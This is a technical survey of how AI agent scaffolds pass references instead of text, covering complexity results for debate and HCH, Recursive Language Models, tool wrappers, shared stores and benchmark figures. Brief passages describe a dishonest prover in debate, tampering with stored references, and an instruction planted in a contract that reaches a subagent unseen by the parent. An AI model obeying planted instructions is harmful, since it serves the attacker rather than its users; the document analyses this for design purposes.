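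Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, reached a comparable result for transformers, the design behind most language models. A single fixed transformer with limited numerical precision can't evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, but an agent built from such transformers, with a memory and simple tools, can compute anything a Turing machine can.

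External storage can also matter on a scale much closer to practice. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) considers a model that can write only about log n tokens of reasoning before it answers. A scaffold searches a network of N points by asking the model at most N² elementary questions and keeping about N bits of notes. It can always tell whether a path connects two given points, and under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the model can't do this alone. The scaffold runs in polynomial time, so the result doesn't depend on an impossibly powerful machine. But the scaffold manages the notes itself, and the model never handles a reference to them.

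### The cost of forty steps

Complexity classes hide large differences in cost. Take a machine that stops after t = 40 steps, and suppose H uses the strategy of asking about one cell at a time. Let A(t) be the number of calls needed to find the machine's state at step t, and B(t) the number needed to find the symbol in one other cell, including the call that receives the question. The first kind of question leads to one question about the previous state and two about cells. The second leads to one of each:

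A(t) = 1 + A(t − 1) + 2B(t − 1)

B(t) = 1 + A(t − 1) + B(t − 1)

Both start at 1 when t = 0. The first values of A are 1, 4, 11, 28, 69 and 168. In the long run, A is √2 times as large as B, because that is the only ratio the two equations preserve. Each extra step therefore multiplies A by 1 + 2/√2 = 1 + √2, or about 2.41. After 40 steps, A is about 4.2 × 10¹⁵. At a million calls a second, the tree would take about 133 years.

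This is the worst case. When a question is about the cell the head has just left, H can skip the second sub-question. If the head moves right at every step, the multiplier falls to about 2.25, but the total is still more than 10¹⁴.

Almost all these calls repeat a question that an earlier call has already answered. There is only one question about step 40. There are at most three about step 39 (on the state and the cells on either side), five about step 38, and so on up to 81 about step 0. The odd numbers from 1 to 81 add up to 41², so there are at most 1,681 different questions, and a scaffold that caches the answers needs at most that many calls. Yang, Srebro and Li mention caching, but their basic model doesn't include it.

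With references, H needs only 40 calls, one for each step. Passing the whole tape as text also takes 40 calls, and a 40-step run touches so few cells that the text would easily fit. Compared with that strategy, references reduce how much each call has to read and write. Once a machine has filled a million cells, each call has to copy out about a million symbols if it passes the tape as text, but only a line or two if it passes a reference.

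| Strategy | Calls for 40 steps | Length of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tape as text | 40 | Grows with the tape |
| One cell at a time, no stored answers | Up to 4.2 × 10¹⁵ | Grows with the number of digits in t |
| One cell at a time, stored answers | Up to 1,681 | Grows with the number of digits in t |
| Tape by reference | 40 | Constant |

The counts leave out the call that receives the original problem, and the question lengths leave out the problem statement.

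### Experiments with recursive models

Yang, Srebro and Li tested recursion on two search problems. In both, a subagent returns a single word, so a reference would have been no shorter than the answer. The results are therefore evidence about recursion with isolated contexts but don't show what references add.

One problem was SAT, which asks whether true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, called clauses. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, to set one variable, call itself on the simplified problem, and try the opposite value if the answer was "No". They trained it on puzzles with up to 30 clauses. In tests on 100 puzzles at each level, the model correctly answered 98% of the easy ones, 95% of the medium ones, and 64% of the hard ones, which had 31 to 50 clauses.

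Larger models that received only a prompt did worse. Qwen3-235B scored 88.0% on easy puzzles and 64.8% on medium ones. The best score on hard puzzles was 52.9%, from LLaMA3.3-70B, where guessing would give 50%. But these models weren't fine-tuned on SAT, so the comparison can't separate the effect of recursion from that of fine-tuning. The score of 64% also has a margin of error of about 9 points, because there were only 100 hard puzzles.

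The other experiment, on Go with a 4×4 board, separates the two effects better. The researchers trained the same tiny 3.18-million-parameter transformer on the same searches in three formats. The first kept everything in a single growing sequence. The second, PENCIL, also used one sequence but allowed the model to erase finished reasoning and keep a summary. The third was recursive, with each call examining one board and returning "Win" or "Lose".

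| Result on unseen positions | Single sequence | PENCIL | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole search correct, usual lengths | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| Whole search correct, longer than in training | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Correct winner | 96.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Correct winner with a valid proof | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Longest context, in tokens | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

All three formats usually produce the right winner, but the single-sequence model often does so without a valid proof. Recursion helps most on longer searches, though even the recursive model gets more than 60% of those wrong.

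*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* offers an explanation for that gap. A model that has the whole sequence in its context may learn a shortcut, such as copying a nearby value that happened to equal the final answer in the training examples. The shortcut fails when the surrounding text changes. A subagent with an isolated context doesn't have the nearby value, so it has to learn the actual rule. On problems like those in training, the single-sequence model catches up once it has enough data. References might have a similar benefit, since they hide even a returned answer until a model opens it, but the paper's experiments don't test that.

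### What the classes mean in practice

No physical machine can solve every problem in EXP at useful sizes, let alone every problem in R. A commenter on Hubinger's post argued from this that if HCH and similar schemes would solve problems outside P when fully trained, nobody can build a fully trained version. Existing arguments for their safety are about that version, the commenter objected, so they don't show that anything people could build is safe. Hubinger broadly agreed that such arguments don't automatically apply to real models, but didn't think this was necessarily bad news for the schemes. It means they need guarantees that hold for imperfect models too.

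Another commenter, who was preparing a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, thought the proofs were still a worthwhile check. In reinforcement learning, this commenter had more faith in a practical algorithm if it came from one proven to work under ideal conditions. The HCH proofs seemed less convincing to them than the debate proof, because nobody expects HCH to work by simulating Turing machines. In the debate proof, two players narrow down a disagreement, the same process that people hope will make debate reward honesty in practice.

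The same commenter thought P was a poor description of what people can do. A person can solve any SAT puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, although SAT in general is probably outside P. Multiplication is in P, but nobody can multiply a trillion numbers. Complexity classes describe how effort grows with problem size, so they don't capture the fixed limits on what a person can do. Hubinger called the proofs "something like analogies" that give a sense of how powerful the proposals are in theory.

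These results also depend heavily on not counting M's running time. Commenters established, after one of them talked to Hubinger, that H's strategy takes polynomial time only under this assumption. A result such as "strong HCH accesses R" therefore describes which answers a limited human could trust from a perfect model, but not how long it would take to get them.

In 2025 Irving proposed a test of whether these results are relevant to safety, which is that they should still hold when everyone involved can consult an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Human judgement is like an oracle because researchers can ask a person questions but can't write the person out as a formula. The theorem that a single powerful prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE fails this test, because its proof rewrites the problem as equations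 and checks them at random points. Nobody can do this when the problem depends on a person's opinions.

The result for debate holds even with an oracle, because two competing provers can still do the job. If each can also cross-examine the other, they reach NEXP, and with pointers to unlimited data they reach R, the class of all problems that a Turing machine can decide. References therefore pass the test, but Irving said that passing is necessary but not sufficient, and called the version with pointers "very silly" because no computer will have unlimited internal state. When a commenter worried that a dishonest prover could keep the judge busy forever, Irving replied that the judge's work stays within a fixed polynomial and that a dishonest prover can't force an honest one to do much more work than usual. Earlier, while at DeepMind, Irving had suspected that R would prove the wrong class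 for market making once a model of practical obstacles existed.

The results for references also assume that nobody can tamper with them, which real systems have to ensure. A copy of H in strong HCH sees only one or two cells of a tape that could be any length, and trusts that #1 still leads to what earlier copies wrote. If somebody changed one distant cell, or attached #1 to a different list, the tree could give the wrong answer even if every later copy followed the rules perfectly, because no copy would see enough of the tape to notice. Market making needs even more protection, because there the adversary supplies the references. H has to confirm that the new tape is the old one with a single step applied. H can do this without reading the whole tape only if H can tell that the rest of the new list is the very same stored list.

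## References to long inputs and tool outputs

Developers of agent systems mostly use references because inputs and tool outputs are often too long to fit in a model's context. Even when the text fits, models answer less accurately as their context grows, an effect researchers call context rot.

### Recursive Language Models

Zhang and colleagues built their Recursive Language Model, or RLM, around a Python session that stays open while the model works. The top-level model writes code to search the variable that holds the prompt, cut it up and send pieces to other calls. After each piece of code runs, the scaffold shows the model only a shortened version of what the code printed. The full results stay in variables. When the code puts an answer in a reserved variable, the scaffold returns its content to the user. (The model in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* has a similar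 name but returns every answer by text.)

Because the answer comes from a variable, it can be longer than anything a single call could write. The code can also call the model inside a loop. For the 300 supplier contracts, a few lines could send each contract to its own call and collect the answers in a list. A nested loop would cover all 44,850 pairs. An agent that has to type out every request to a subagent couldn't cover that many pairs.

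The top-level model's context still fills up, though slowly. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, GPT-5's 272,000-token context has room for 136 turns, but each turn can start any number of calls.

Zhang and colleagues tested RLMs on four benchmarks, with GPT-5 at the top and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answering the sub-calls:

- CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about collections of program code, from 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens long.
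- BrowseComp-Plus has 150 questions that each require piecing together several of 1,000 documents, which come to between 6 and 11 million tokens.
- OOLONG has 50 tasks that require labelling nearly every entry in a 131,000-token list by meaning and combining the labels.
- OOLONG-Pairs has 20 tasks that depend on nearly every pair of entries in a 32,000-token list.

The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost of a task in brackets.

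| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the prompt pasted in | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Repeated summaries | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| RLM without sub-calls | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| RLM with one level of sub-calls | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
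| RLM with three levels | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

GPT-5 alone scores zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents don't fit in its context. The summaries were at a disadvantage because they came from GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model used to save money.

The RLM without sub-calls isolates the effect of the reference. The reference accounts for nearly all of the improvement on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, but on OOLONG it made GPT-5 slightly worse, by four tasks out of 50. Code can't interpret an entry's meaning, so a model without sub-calls has to rely on rules such as searching for keywords. With sub-calls, a model can read each entry, and the score rises to 56.

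Zhang and colleagues also ran two ordinary coding agents, Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, with the prompt either pasted in or saved to a file.

| Agent and model | Prompt | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.1 | Pasted | 12.0 | 0.0 | 40.2 | 0.1 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.1 | In a file | 62.0 | 84.0 | 48.0 | 6.5 |
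| OpenCode, GPT-5 | Pasted | 18.0 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 3.1 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5 | In a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| OpenCode, Qwen3-Coder | Pasted | 12.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenCode, Qwen3-Coder | In a file | 40.0 | 58.0 | 24.0 | 2.1 |

OpenCode with its prompt in a file did slightly better than the one-level RLM on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, so those tasks need some kind of reference, but it doesn't have to be a Python variable. Using a file also cut Claude Code's average cost per OOLONG task from $3.43 to $0.98. But Qwen3-Coder's OOLONG score fell from 36 to 24 when its prompt was moved to a file. On OOLONG-Pairs, both agents scored far below the RLM.

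The typical RLM run costs less than pasting the prompt into GPT-5, but the average is higher because a few runs go badly wrong. The RLM with two levels of sub-calls averaged $1.10 per OOLONG task, with a standard deviation of $3.25. On BrowseComp-Plus, the one-level RLM averaged $0.99 per question, while having GPT-5-mini read every document would cost between $1.50 and $2.75. The RLM saved money by searching for promising documents and leaving most of the others unread.

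### How RLMs fail

RLMs need a model that writes code well and doesn't make too many sub-calls. Without a warning in its instructions, Qwen3-Coder made thousands of sub-calls for basic tasks. Extra levels of sub-calls also lowered its CodeQA score, from 66 with none to 44 with three. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop to the model's frequent syntax errors, which can recur at every level.

Models also mix up references and text. An RLM has one command for typing its final answer and another for naming the variable that holds it. Zhang and colleagues collected examples of Qwen3-Coder's work to train a smaller model, and found that Qwen3-Coder had misused the command for typed answers in 16% of turns and the command for variables in 13%. A model that picks the wrong command can send the user a variable's name instead of its content. Some models also submitted their plan as the final answer.

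On LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of long reasoning problems made of linked sub-problems, performance depends heavily on dividing up the task well. Running GPT-5.2 as an RLM raised its overall score from 38.7 to 50.6, mostly through large gains in logic and chess, but its score fell from 26.0 to 5.6 in mathematics and from 40.4 to 11.0 in computer science. Hints about how to break up the problems raised those two scores to 32.0 and 46.0, so the model could solve many of the pieces but hadn't found the right ones by itself.

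### Training models to use references

In the newest follow-up, *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) train models to work this way and argue that references can turn an unfamiliar long task into many familiar short ones. (This report calls a harness a scaffold.) Whether the input is 30,000 or 4 million tokens, the top-level model receives a similar description and each sub-call reads a short passage.

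A small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was trained only on short tasks and tested on versions 2 to 64 times longer. The length increased most in a task about finding repeated items in a text. Training used two target items in up to 64,000 tokens, and the test used eight in up to 4 million.

The model trained with everything pasted into its context often scored higher than the RLM on short tasks, but its improvement didn't carry over to long ones. The RLM's scores on long tasks rose along with its scores on short ones. A scaffold with a Python session but no sub-calls also did well on tasks that a program could solve entirely, but the RLM did best on tasks that required reading each entry, such as OOLONG.

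The researchers also trained the model in Pi, a coding agent with subagents and a file for the input. Even with the file, the model learned habits that worked on short inputs but failed on long ones, such as reading fixed portions of the file or writing out long lists by hand.

The same team then trained RLM-27B on easy, artificial versions of the situations a model encounters inside an RLM, including fake sub-calls. On eight hard benchmarks, it scored 26.9% higher on average than Qwen3.8-27B without this training in the same scaffold, using a third of the turns and about half the tokens. Both models had references, so the result measures the effect of training a model to use them. It suggests that much of the inefficiency of earlier RLMs came from the models' lack of such training.

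### An agent's own history

During a long job, an agent's record of its own work also outgrows its context. Most agents replace the record with a summary. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) compare this to a game in which a sender reads the record and writes one message of limited length. A receiver then gets a question and has to answer it from the message alone. They prove that, for a given set of questions and error rate, the shortest summary that suffices is exactly as long as the shortest message that suffices in the game.

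Known limits on such messages therefore apply to summaries, however capable the model that writes them. Suppose a reader must use the message to tell whether particular items appeared in the record, out of a vast number of possible items. If the reader must recognize every item that appeared, and may wrongly accept one that didn't with probability ε, the message needs about log₂(1/ε) bits per item in the record. For 15,000 items and a 1% error rate, that is about 12 kilobytes.

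Real summaries can do far worse than the limit. Tirmazi and colleagues gave 15,000 items to Anthropic's compaction service and told it that the only questions would be about which items were in the list. Answers based on the result were little better than guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for testing membership, did much better in the same space.

Agents usually keep the full record in storage but don't go back to it, because summarizing it again for each question would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that a new 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token record from Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. With a reference to the record, the agent can search it after it receives a question.

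In *Harness as a Language*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with JAZ, a framework that makes everything the model sees, including the record of its own work, available as a Python variable. When an agent's context is nearly full, JAZ prompts it to hand the rest of the job to a subagent. The subagent gets a summary, a list of next steps and a reference to the full record.

Li and colleagues tested JAZ on StuLife, a benchmark that simulates a student's year through 1,284 tasks in a fixed order. A run takes more than 7,000 interactions, and 207 of the graded tasks require a detail from more than 50 tasks earlier. On those tasks, JAZ scored 73% with the small model GPT-5.4 nano. It scored 39% when they removed the variables for the prompt and the record but kept the Python session and subagents. Letta, a system with a purpose-built memory, scored between 62% and 67%, and JAZ cost 20%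 to 30% as much as Letta.

The gap between 73% and 39% is strong evidence that references to an agent's history help, because the two versions were otherwise nearly identical. The advantage was much smaller on AppWorld, where the agent tries to improve its own instructions and tools from one task to the next. JAZ scored 74% there with the variables and 71% without them.

### Tools that accept references

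An agent can also use references without writing any code. Labate, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents*, put a wrapper around each of an agent's tools. A wrapper has three components:

1. An input module checks each argument. If the argument is a reference, the module replaces it with the stored value.
2. The original tool runs as usual, with no changes to its code.
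3. An output module stores a large result and gives the model a reference, along with instructions for using it.

The reference is a path made from the tool's name and a unique identifier. If a result has several named parts, each part gets its own path, so the model can pass only the part the next tool needs. A separate tool opens the final result for the user.

Labate and colleagues at IBM tested the wrappers on a chemistry problem. One tool takes a molecule and computes a three-dimensional grid of 2,097,152 numbers that describes its electrons. Another takes a grid and finds molecules with similar ones. Without wrappers, the agent crashed when the first tool returned the grid. With wrappers, it passed the grid's path to the second tool and finished in 34 seconds on average, using 1,234 tokens. The researchers estimate that pasting in the grid would have taken about 20.8 million tokens.

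The paper also tests a task that can be done with or without references, listing the ingredients in a product's safety data sheet. Over 50 runs with each method, references cut the average token count from 6,411 to 842 and the average time from 43 seconds to 11. The token counts apparently leave out some of what the model read, since a single call in the paper's example run of the molecule task has a prompt of 2,857 tokens. The paper doesn't compare the accuracy of the two methods.

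Both tasks suit references unusually well because the next tool accepts exactly what the previous tool produced, so the model doesn't need to interpret the grid or read the safety sheet. If the formats didn't match, the model couldn't convert the stored value or look at part of it. Labate and colleagues leave both abilities to future work.

### Live objects in a program

*Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs*, by Cheng, Weber and colleagues (2025), goes further and lets a model work on the data of a running program. In their system, Nightjar, a programmer writes a plain English instruction inside a Python program and marks the variables it concerns. The model then issues requests to look up a variable, follow a reference, change a value or leave a loop, and the system carries them out on the program's real data.

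One example is a program that stores which scientific papers cite which others. A user types "Update the graph so paper 5 cites 14." In an ordinary version, the scaffold pastes the whole graph into the prompt and the model has to write out the whole updated graph, with many chances to make a mistake. With Nightjar, the model only adds 5 to the entry for paper 14. On a graph of 25 papers and six requests, Nightjar passed 83% of the tests, compared with 33% for the copying version, but it took 77 seconds instead of 31.

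Cheng and colleagues then made the graph larger, using GPT-4.1 as the model. Below 100 papers, copying was generally faster and cheaper, though usually less accurate. Its cost grew with the graph, and beyond about 1,000 papers the text no longer fit in the context, so copying failed on every request. Nightjar's cost grew more slowly because the model read only the parts it needed, and it could still answer questions about graphs too large to copy.

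The benefit was modest across 25 test programs, most of which had little data. With Claude Sonnet 4, Nightjar passed 85% of tests and took 26 seconds on average, while ordinary programs passed 78% and took 8 seconds. With GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller model, Nightjar passed 40% and ordinary programs passed 68%. Following references takes several correct steps in a row, and a weaker model more often gets one of them wrong.

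*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents Native Python Object-Oriented Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that uses the same idea. It represents an agent as a Python object whose functions are the actions the model can take. When a function receives a list of 100 numbers, the model sees the variable's name, type and length, and the first and last five numbers, but its code can still use all 100. A table with millions of rows takes up about as much of the context as a short one.

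Furgale and colleagues gave ten models 88 short tests of whether they could use this interface, five times each, and the models passed 97.9%. They did worst on a test that required judging the sentiment of a batch of texts and keeping track of each result. The four smaller models passed it 40% of the time and the six larger ones 77%.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, NVIDIA's agent solved 82.2% with GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting and used about 1.1 million tokens per task. OpenCode solved 78.6% with 1.3 million, and Pi 78.2% with 2.2 million. Furgale and colleagues credit references for part of the token savings, since tool outputs stay in variables instead of accumulating in the conversation, but they didn't test the agent without references. Some of the higher score could also come from NVIDIA's agent having to give evidence and a way to check its work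 before it can finish, while OpenCode stops whenever the model replies without using a tool.

Both systems give up the immutability that Christiano and Ought insisted on, so a model's mistake in the citation graph can affect the rest of the program. Live objects also make model-written code harder to isolate. NVIDIA's agent runs that code in its own process because using a separate sandbox would mean copying the data. Furgale and colleagues recommend sandboxing the whole agent.

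Of the 14 other frameworks examined, ten mainly use files as references. Any program can read a file, but the model has to work out the data's structure again from the text.

### Answering from the wrong file

A model given a reference has to decide what to open, and it can choose badly. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water. For each of 158 multiple-choice questions, an agent set up a simulation, ran it and used the report to answer. The wrong options usually differed from the right one only in the last digit, and the reports were up to 846,800 characters long.

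In one condition, the scaffold pasted the report into the agent's context, cutting it to 100,000 characters if necessary. In another, the agent got a table of contents with line numbers and could open any section. The simulation and the available tools were the same in both conditions.

PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers could rerun all 11,007 simulations the agents had set up. For each numerical question, they checked whether the agent had computed the right value, whether that value had reached the agent's context, and whether it had chosen the matching option.

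| Share of cases | GPT-5.2, pasted | GPT-5.2, table of contents | GPT-5.1, pasted | GPT-5.1, table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed the right value | 65.0% | 62.5% | 52.6% | 54.5% |
| Saw the value, if computed | 96.6% | 90.7% | 98.6% | 85.3% |
| Answered with it, if seen | 95.3% | 82.4% | 94.4% | 85.3% |

Multiplying the three rows gives the share of numerical questions that the agent answered correctly after seeing the right value. For GPT-5.2, this share falls from about 60% to 47%, although the model computed the value almost as often. Lucky guesses offset some of this drop. Over all runs and questions, the table of contents lowered accuracy by 7.9 points for GPT-5.2 and 11.3 points for GPT-5.1. It made no clear difference for GPT-5.4 or two Claude models.

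The drop for GPT-5.2 could have been chance, so the researchers ran a tighter comparison. They stopped 131 of its runs just after the first successful simulation, then continued each one three times with the report pasted in and three times with the table of contents. The agent got 280 of 393 answers right with the pasted report and 243 with the table of contents, a drop of 9.4 points. The continuations of each run were identical until they were split, so the way the report was presented must have caused the loss.

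This was because the agents often didn't open the report. GPT-5.2 skipped it in 60% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 53%, GPT-5.4 in 42% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in about 10%. Agents can also have PHREEQC write chosen values to a second file, which gives the same results with more digits, and they often answered from that file. In one case the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the agent's own file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 cut off the last digits instead of rounding, and chose 2.750. When cutting off digits and rounding led to different options, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong one 26 times out of 35, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 once out of 35.

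The GPT models' mistakes don't seem to come simply from being bad at rounding, because telling them to round correctly didn't help. GPT-5.2 still made the mistake 17 times out of 25. Telling the models to take the answer from the report almost eliminated the skipping, and agents that saw the right value then answered with it about 99% of the time.

The size of the effect depends on this set-up, in which two files give the same number with different precision and the last digit decides the answer. The researchers didn't use reasoning settings for the GPT models, so they don't know whether more reasoning would prevent the mistake. References also don't always hurt accuracy on material that fits in the context. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues cite two comparisons with different results. In one, by Sen and colleagues, putting search results in files lowered accuracy for nine of ten combinations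 of model and scaffold. In the other, by McMillan, putting a database's description in files slightly helped the strongest models.

### When a reference is worth using

The effect on cost is fairly easy to estimate. An agent normally rereads its whole context at every call, so a pasted tool output of L tokens costs kL tokens if k calls remain. Suppose that with a reference, the agent opens a fraction q of the output and needs s extra calls to do so, each of which rereads the C tokens already in its context. Ignoring the label itself and any discount for text the model has read before, the reference is cheaper when

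k(1 − q)L > sC

With ten calls left, 15,000 tokens in the context, and two extra calls to open a tenth of the output, copying and using a reference break even when the output is about 3,300 tokens long. The same pattern appeared in Nightjar's graph experiment, where copying was more efficient for small graphs and references were more efficient for large ones. If the agent opens the entire output, the reference saves nothing.

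Accuracy depends on whether the model can identify which content the task requires. A reference doesn't reduce accuracy when code or another tool can process the content, as with the molecule grid. The risk is greatest when the label and preview give no sign of something important in the text. In the contracts example, if nothing in the parent's context indicates that suppliers differ in who pays for late shipments, the parent has no reason to open the delivery clauses. It might have detected the difference if the clauses had been in its context.

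For these reasons, several systems paste short content and use references for the rest. When Zhang, Chundur and colleagues pasted in reports of up to 100,000 characters and gave only a table of contents for longer ones, GPT-5.2 skipped the report in just 5% of runs, and its accuracy returned to within about a point of its level with pasted reports. Nightjar shows the model the values of the variables in its instruction at the start, which cut the average run with Claude Sonnet 4 from 71 seconds to 26 without lowering the pass rate. NVIDIA's framework pastes arguments in full, up to a size limit, when the model has only one call and so can't open anything.

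Telling the model which reference to trust helps with longer content. GPT-5.4 got 81.6% of the chemistry questions right when it was given the table of contents and told to answer from the report, about eight percentage points more than when the report was pasted in.

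## References between agents that share files or memory

An agent that reopens a tool output it stored earlier can trace the output to its own tool call. In a team, an agent often opens an entry in shared files or memory that another agent wrote, and it may lack information about that agent's task. Other agents may also have changed the entry since it was written.

In June 2025, Anthropic described the research feature of its Claude app, in which a lead agent plans an investigation and sends out subagents to search. It advised letting subagents save long results, such as code or reports, to a file system and return only a reference, because content can become distorted when it passes through the lead agent. Researchers have since measured parts of the benefit in experiments.

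### Passing on a result the parent hasn't read

Cao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *MechMath Agent Team*, describe a system for research mathematics in which the parent, called the orchestrator, hands files from one subagent to another without reading them. One exchange goes like this:

1. The orchestrator starts a "sketcher", which breaks proofs into lemmas, and gives it one file containing the problem and its background.
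2. The sketcher works in its own directory. It can read some files from elsewhere, but this is the only place it can write.
3. It writes the lemmas to a report file and submits the file to the orchestrator.
4. The orchestrator updates a ledger of tasks, owners and progress. Subagents can't change the ledger, so none of them can mark its own work as finished.
5. The orchestrator starts a "verifier" and hands over the file with the proposition to check, still without looking inside.
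6. The verifier opens the file and writes its verdict in a directory of its own.

File permissions stop the verifier from altering what the sketcher wrote. The system can also record a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if the content changes.

Suppose subagent A produces a marked-up supplier contract of 20,000 tokens that subagent B needs. If the contract is passed as text, A writes it, the parent reads it and writes it again into B's prompt, and B reads it. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, count each output token as five input tokens, which is roughly the price ratio for Claude Opus 4.8. Writing the contract twice and reading it twice therefore costs as much as 240,000 input tokens. With a reference, A writes it once and B reads it once, which costs as much as 120,000.

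Such copying is common. *Token Coherence* (2026) cites a benchmark in which duplicates made up 86% of tokens in teams of equals and 72% in teams arranged in a line. But a reference removes only the copies that pass through the parent. Ten subagents that each open the contract will still read 200,000 tokens in total. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a team can send fewer tokens between agents and still cost more to run if each agent's prompt gets longer.

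### What repeated summaries lose

A parent agent would usually summarize a contract rather than retype all of it, and the next agent might summarize the summary. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured what gets lost, using 56 small text games with hidden rules. Each game's rules fit into 300 characters. Agents nearly always win when given the rules and nearly always lose when given nothing.

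In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In another, a chain of eight agents played one round each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. All six models learned less in the chain. Between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its history was lost when agents passed on only notes, and after eight rounds the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four.

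Liu then changed one thing at a time. When every new agent received the complete record of earlier rounds, the chain did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did not itself hurt performance. Most of the loss came from repeatedly summarizing earlier summaries. When agents still received 300 characters but each note's writer could read the complete record, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss on the games where it was largest. With the model gpt-6.1-sol, those notes contained 47% of a game's rules, compared with 24% for notes based on the previous note and one new round.

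A reference to the original record gives every later agent a chance to avoid this, but the agent has to decide to open it, whereas Liu put the record directly into the writer's context.

The parent can also omit information that a subagent needs. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an orchestrator directed subagents that built software, and each call to a subagent started a new conversation. In 29 of 292 builds, the orchestrator had a required detail of the input or output format but left it out of every call. On compliance tasks, these builds scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the others. The subagents shared a workspace whose files persisted between calls, so saving the specification there and including its path in every prompt would have given them access to the detail even when the orchestrator left it out.

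### What the parent no longer checks

A parent that reads a result before passing it from A to B can catch errors in it. If A mistakenly marked a price schedule as the termination terms, for example, the parent might well notice. When the parent passes a reference instead of the text, only B can catch the mistake, and B may never have seen the instructions A was given. An instruction planted in a contract can also reach B through A without the parent seeing it.

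In Cao and colleagues' system, a file can reach other subagents only after it has passed validation and the orchestrator has approved it. The orchestrator hasn't read the file, so its approval can be no more reliable than the validation. This works well for mathematics, where the system can translate an argument into the formal language Lean and have a computer check every step. The system solved 11 problems in two months. No program can check in the same way whether a subagent has interpreted a termination clause correctly, so to check the contracts, the parent has to either assign a third agent to read them or read a sample itself.

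### Designs for a shared store

Sharing through a common store is older than language models. In Hearsay-II, a speech recognition system from the 1970s, separate programs posted guesses about sounds and words on a common "blackboard", where other programs could build on them. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), later research on multi-agent systems added "artifacts" to the agents' environment. These were persistent objects with their own state that any agent could use. Google and others now call stored results "artifacts" too.

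Current designs differ in who controls an entry and how much an agent sees of it before opening it.

| Store | Who names an entry | Who may open it | Can it change? | How long it lasts | What an agent sees first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files written by subagents | The subagent or the scaffold | Any agent with read permission | Yes, unless permissions prevent it | Until something deletes the file | A path and whatever the subagent reports |
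| Message pool or blackboard | The scaffold, often by sender or topic | Usually the whole team | Pools mostly just grow, while agents can often edit a blackboard | Usually one task | The full text |
| Shared memory block in Letta | The developer, with a label | Every attached agent | Yes, unless it is read-only | Until someone deletes it | The full text |
| Artifact in Google's Agent Development Kit | The code that saves it, with a file name | Agents in the same session, or in any session with that user | Saving again adds a new version | Until a restart or deletion, depending on the storage | The file name |
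| Artifact in the Agent2Agent protocol | The agent that produced it | The client that requested the task | A revision normally needs a new task | As long as the producing agent's operator keeps it | A name and description, often with the content |
| Resource link in the Model Context Protocol | The server, with a web-style address | Applications the server lets in | Yes, the server can change it | As long as the server keeps it | A name, and sometimes a description, type and size |

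Shared message pools and memory blocks give agents text instead of references. In MetaGPT, a framework that imitates a software company, agents publish documents to a pool and subscribe to the kinds their roles need. Matching documents then enter their contexts as text. A Letta memory block is part of the prompt of every agent attached to it, so no agent can miss its contents by failing to open it. However, a 2,000-token block shared by 20 agents takes up 40,000 tokens of context in total, even if none of them needs it.

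In Google's kit, each save under a file name creates a numbered version. A reference that includes the version number always leads to the same content, which is what Christiano and Ought wanted for every entry. A reference with only the file name leads to the latest version, so two subagents that receive it a minute apart may read different texts.

Agent2Agent and the Model Context Protocol connect systems that may belong to different companies. With Agent2Agent, one agent sends another a task and gets artifacts back. An artifact can contain the result itself or an address where the client can fetch it, and a later message can refer to earlier tasks by ID instead of repeating their results. The Model Context Protocol connects models to tools and data, and a tool can return a link in place of a long output. The application around the model normally controls whether the linked content is fetched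 and shown to the model, so a model may have a link to a document but no way to open it.

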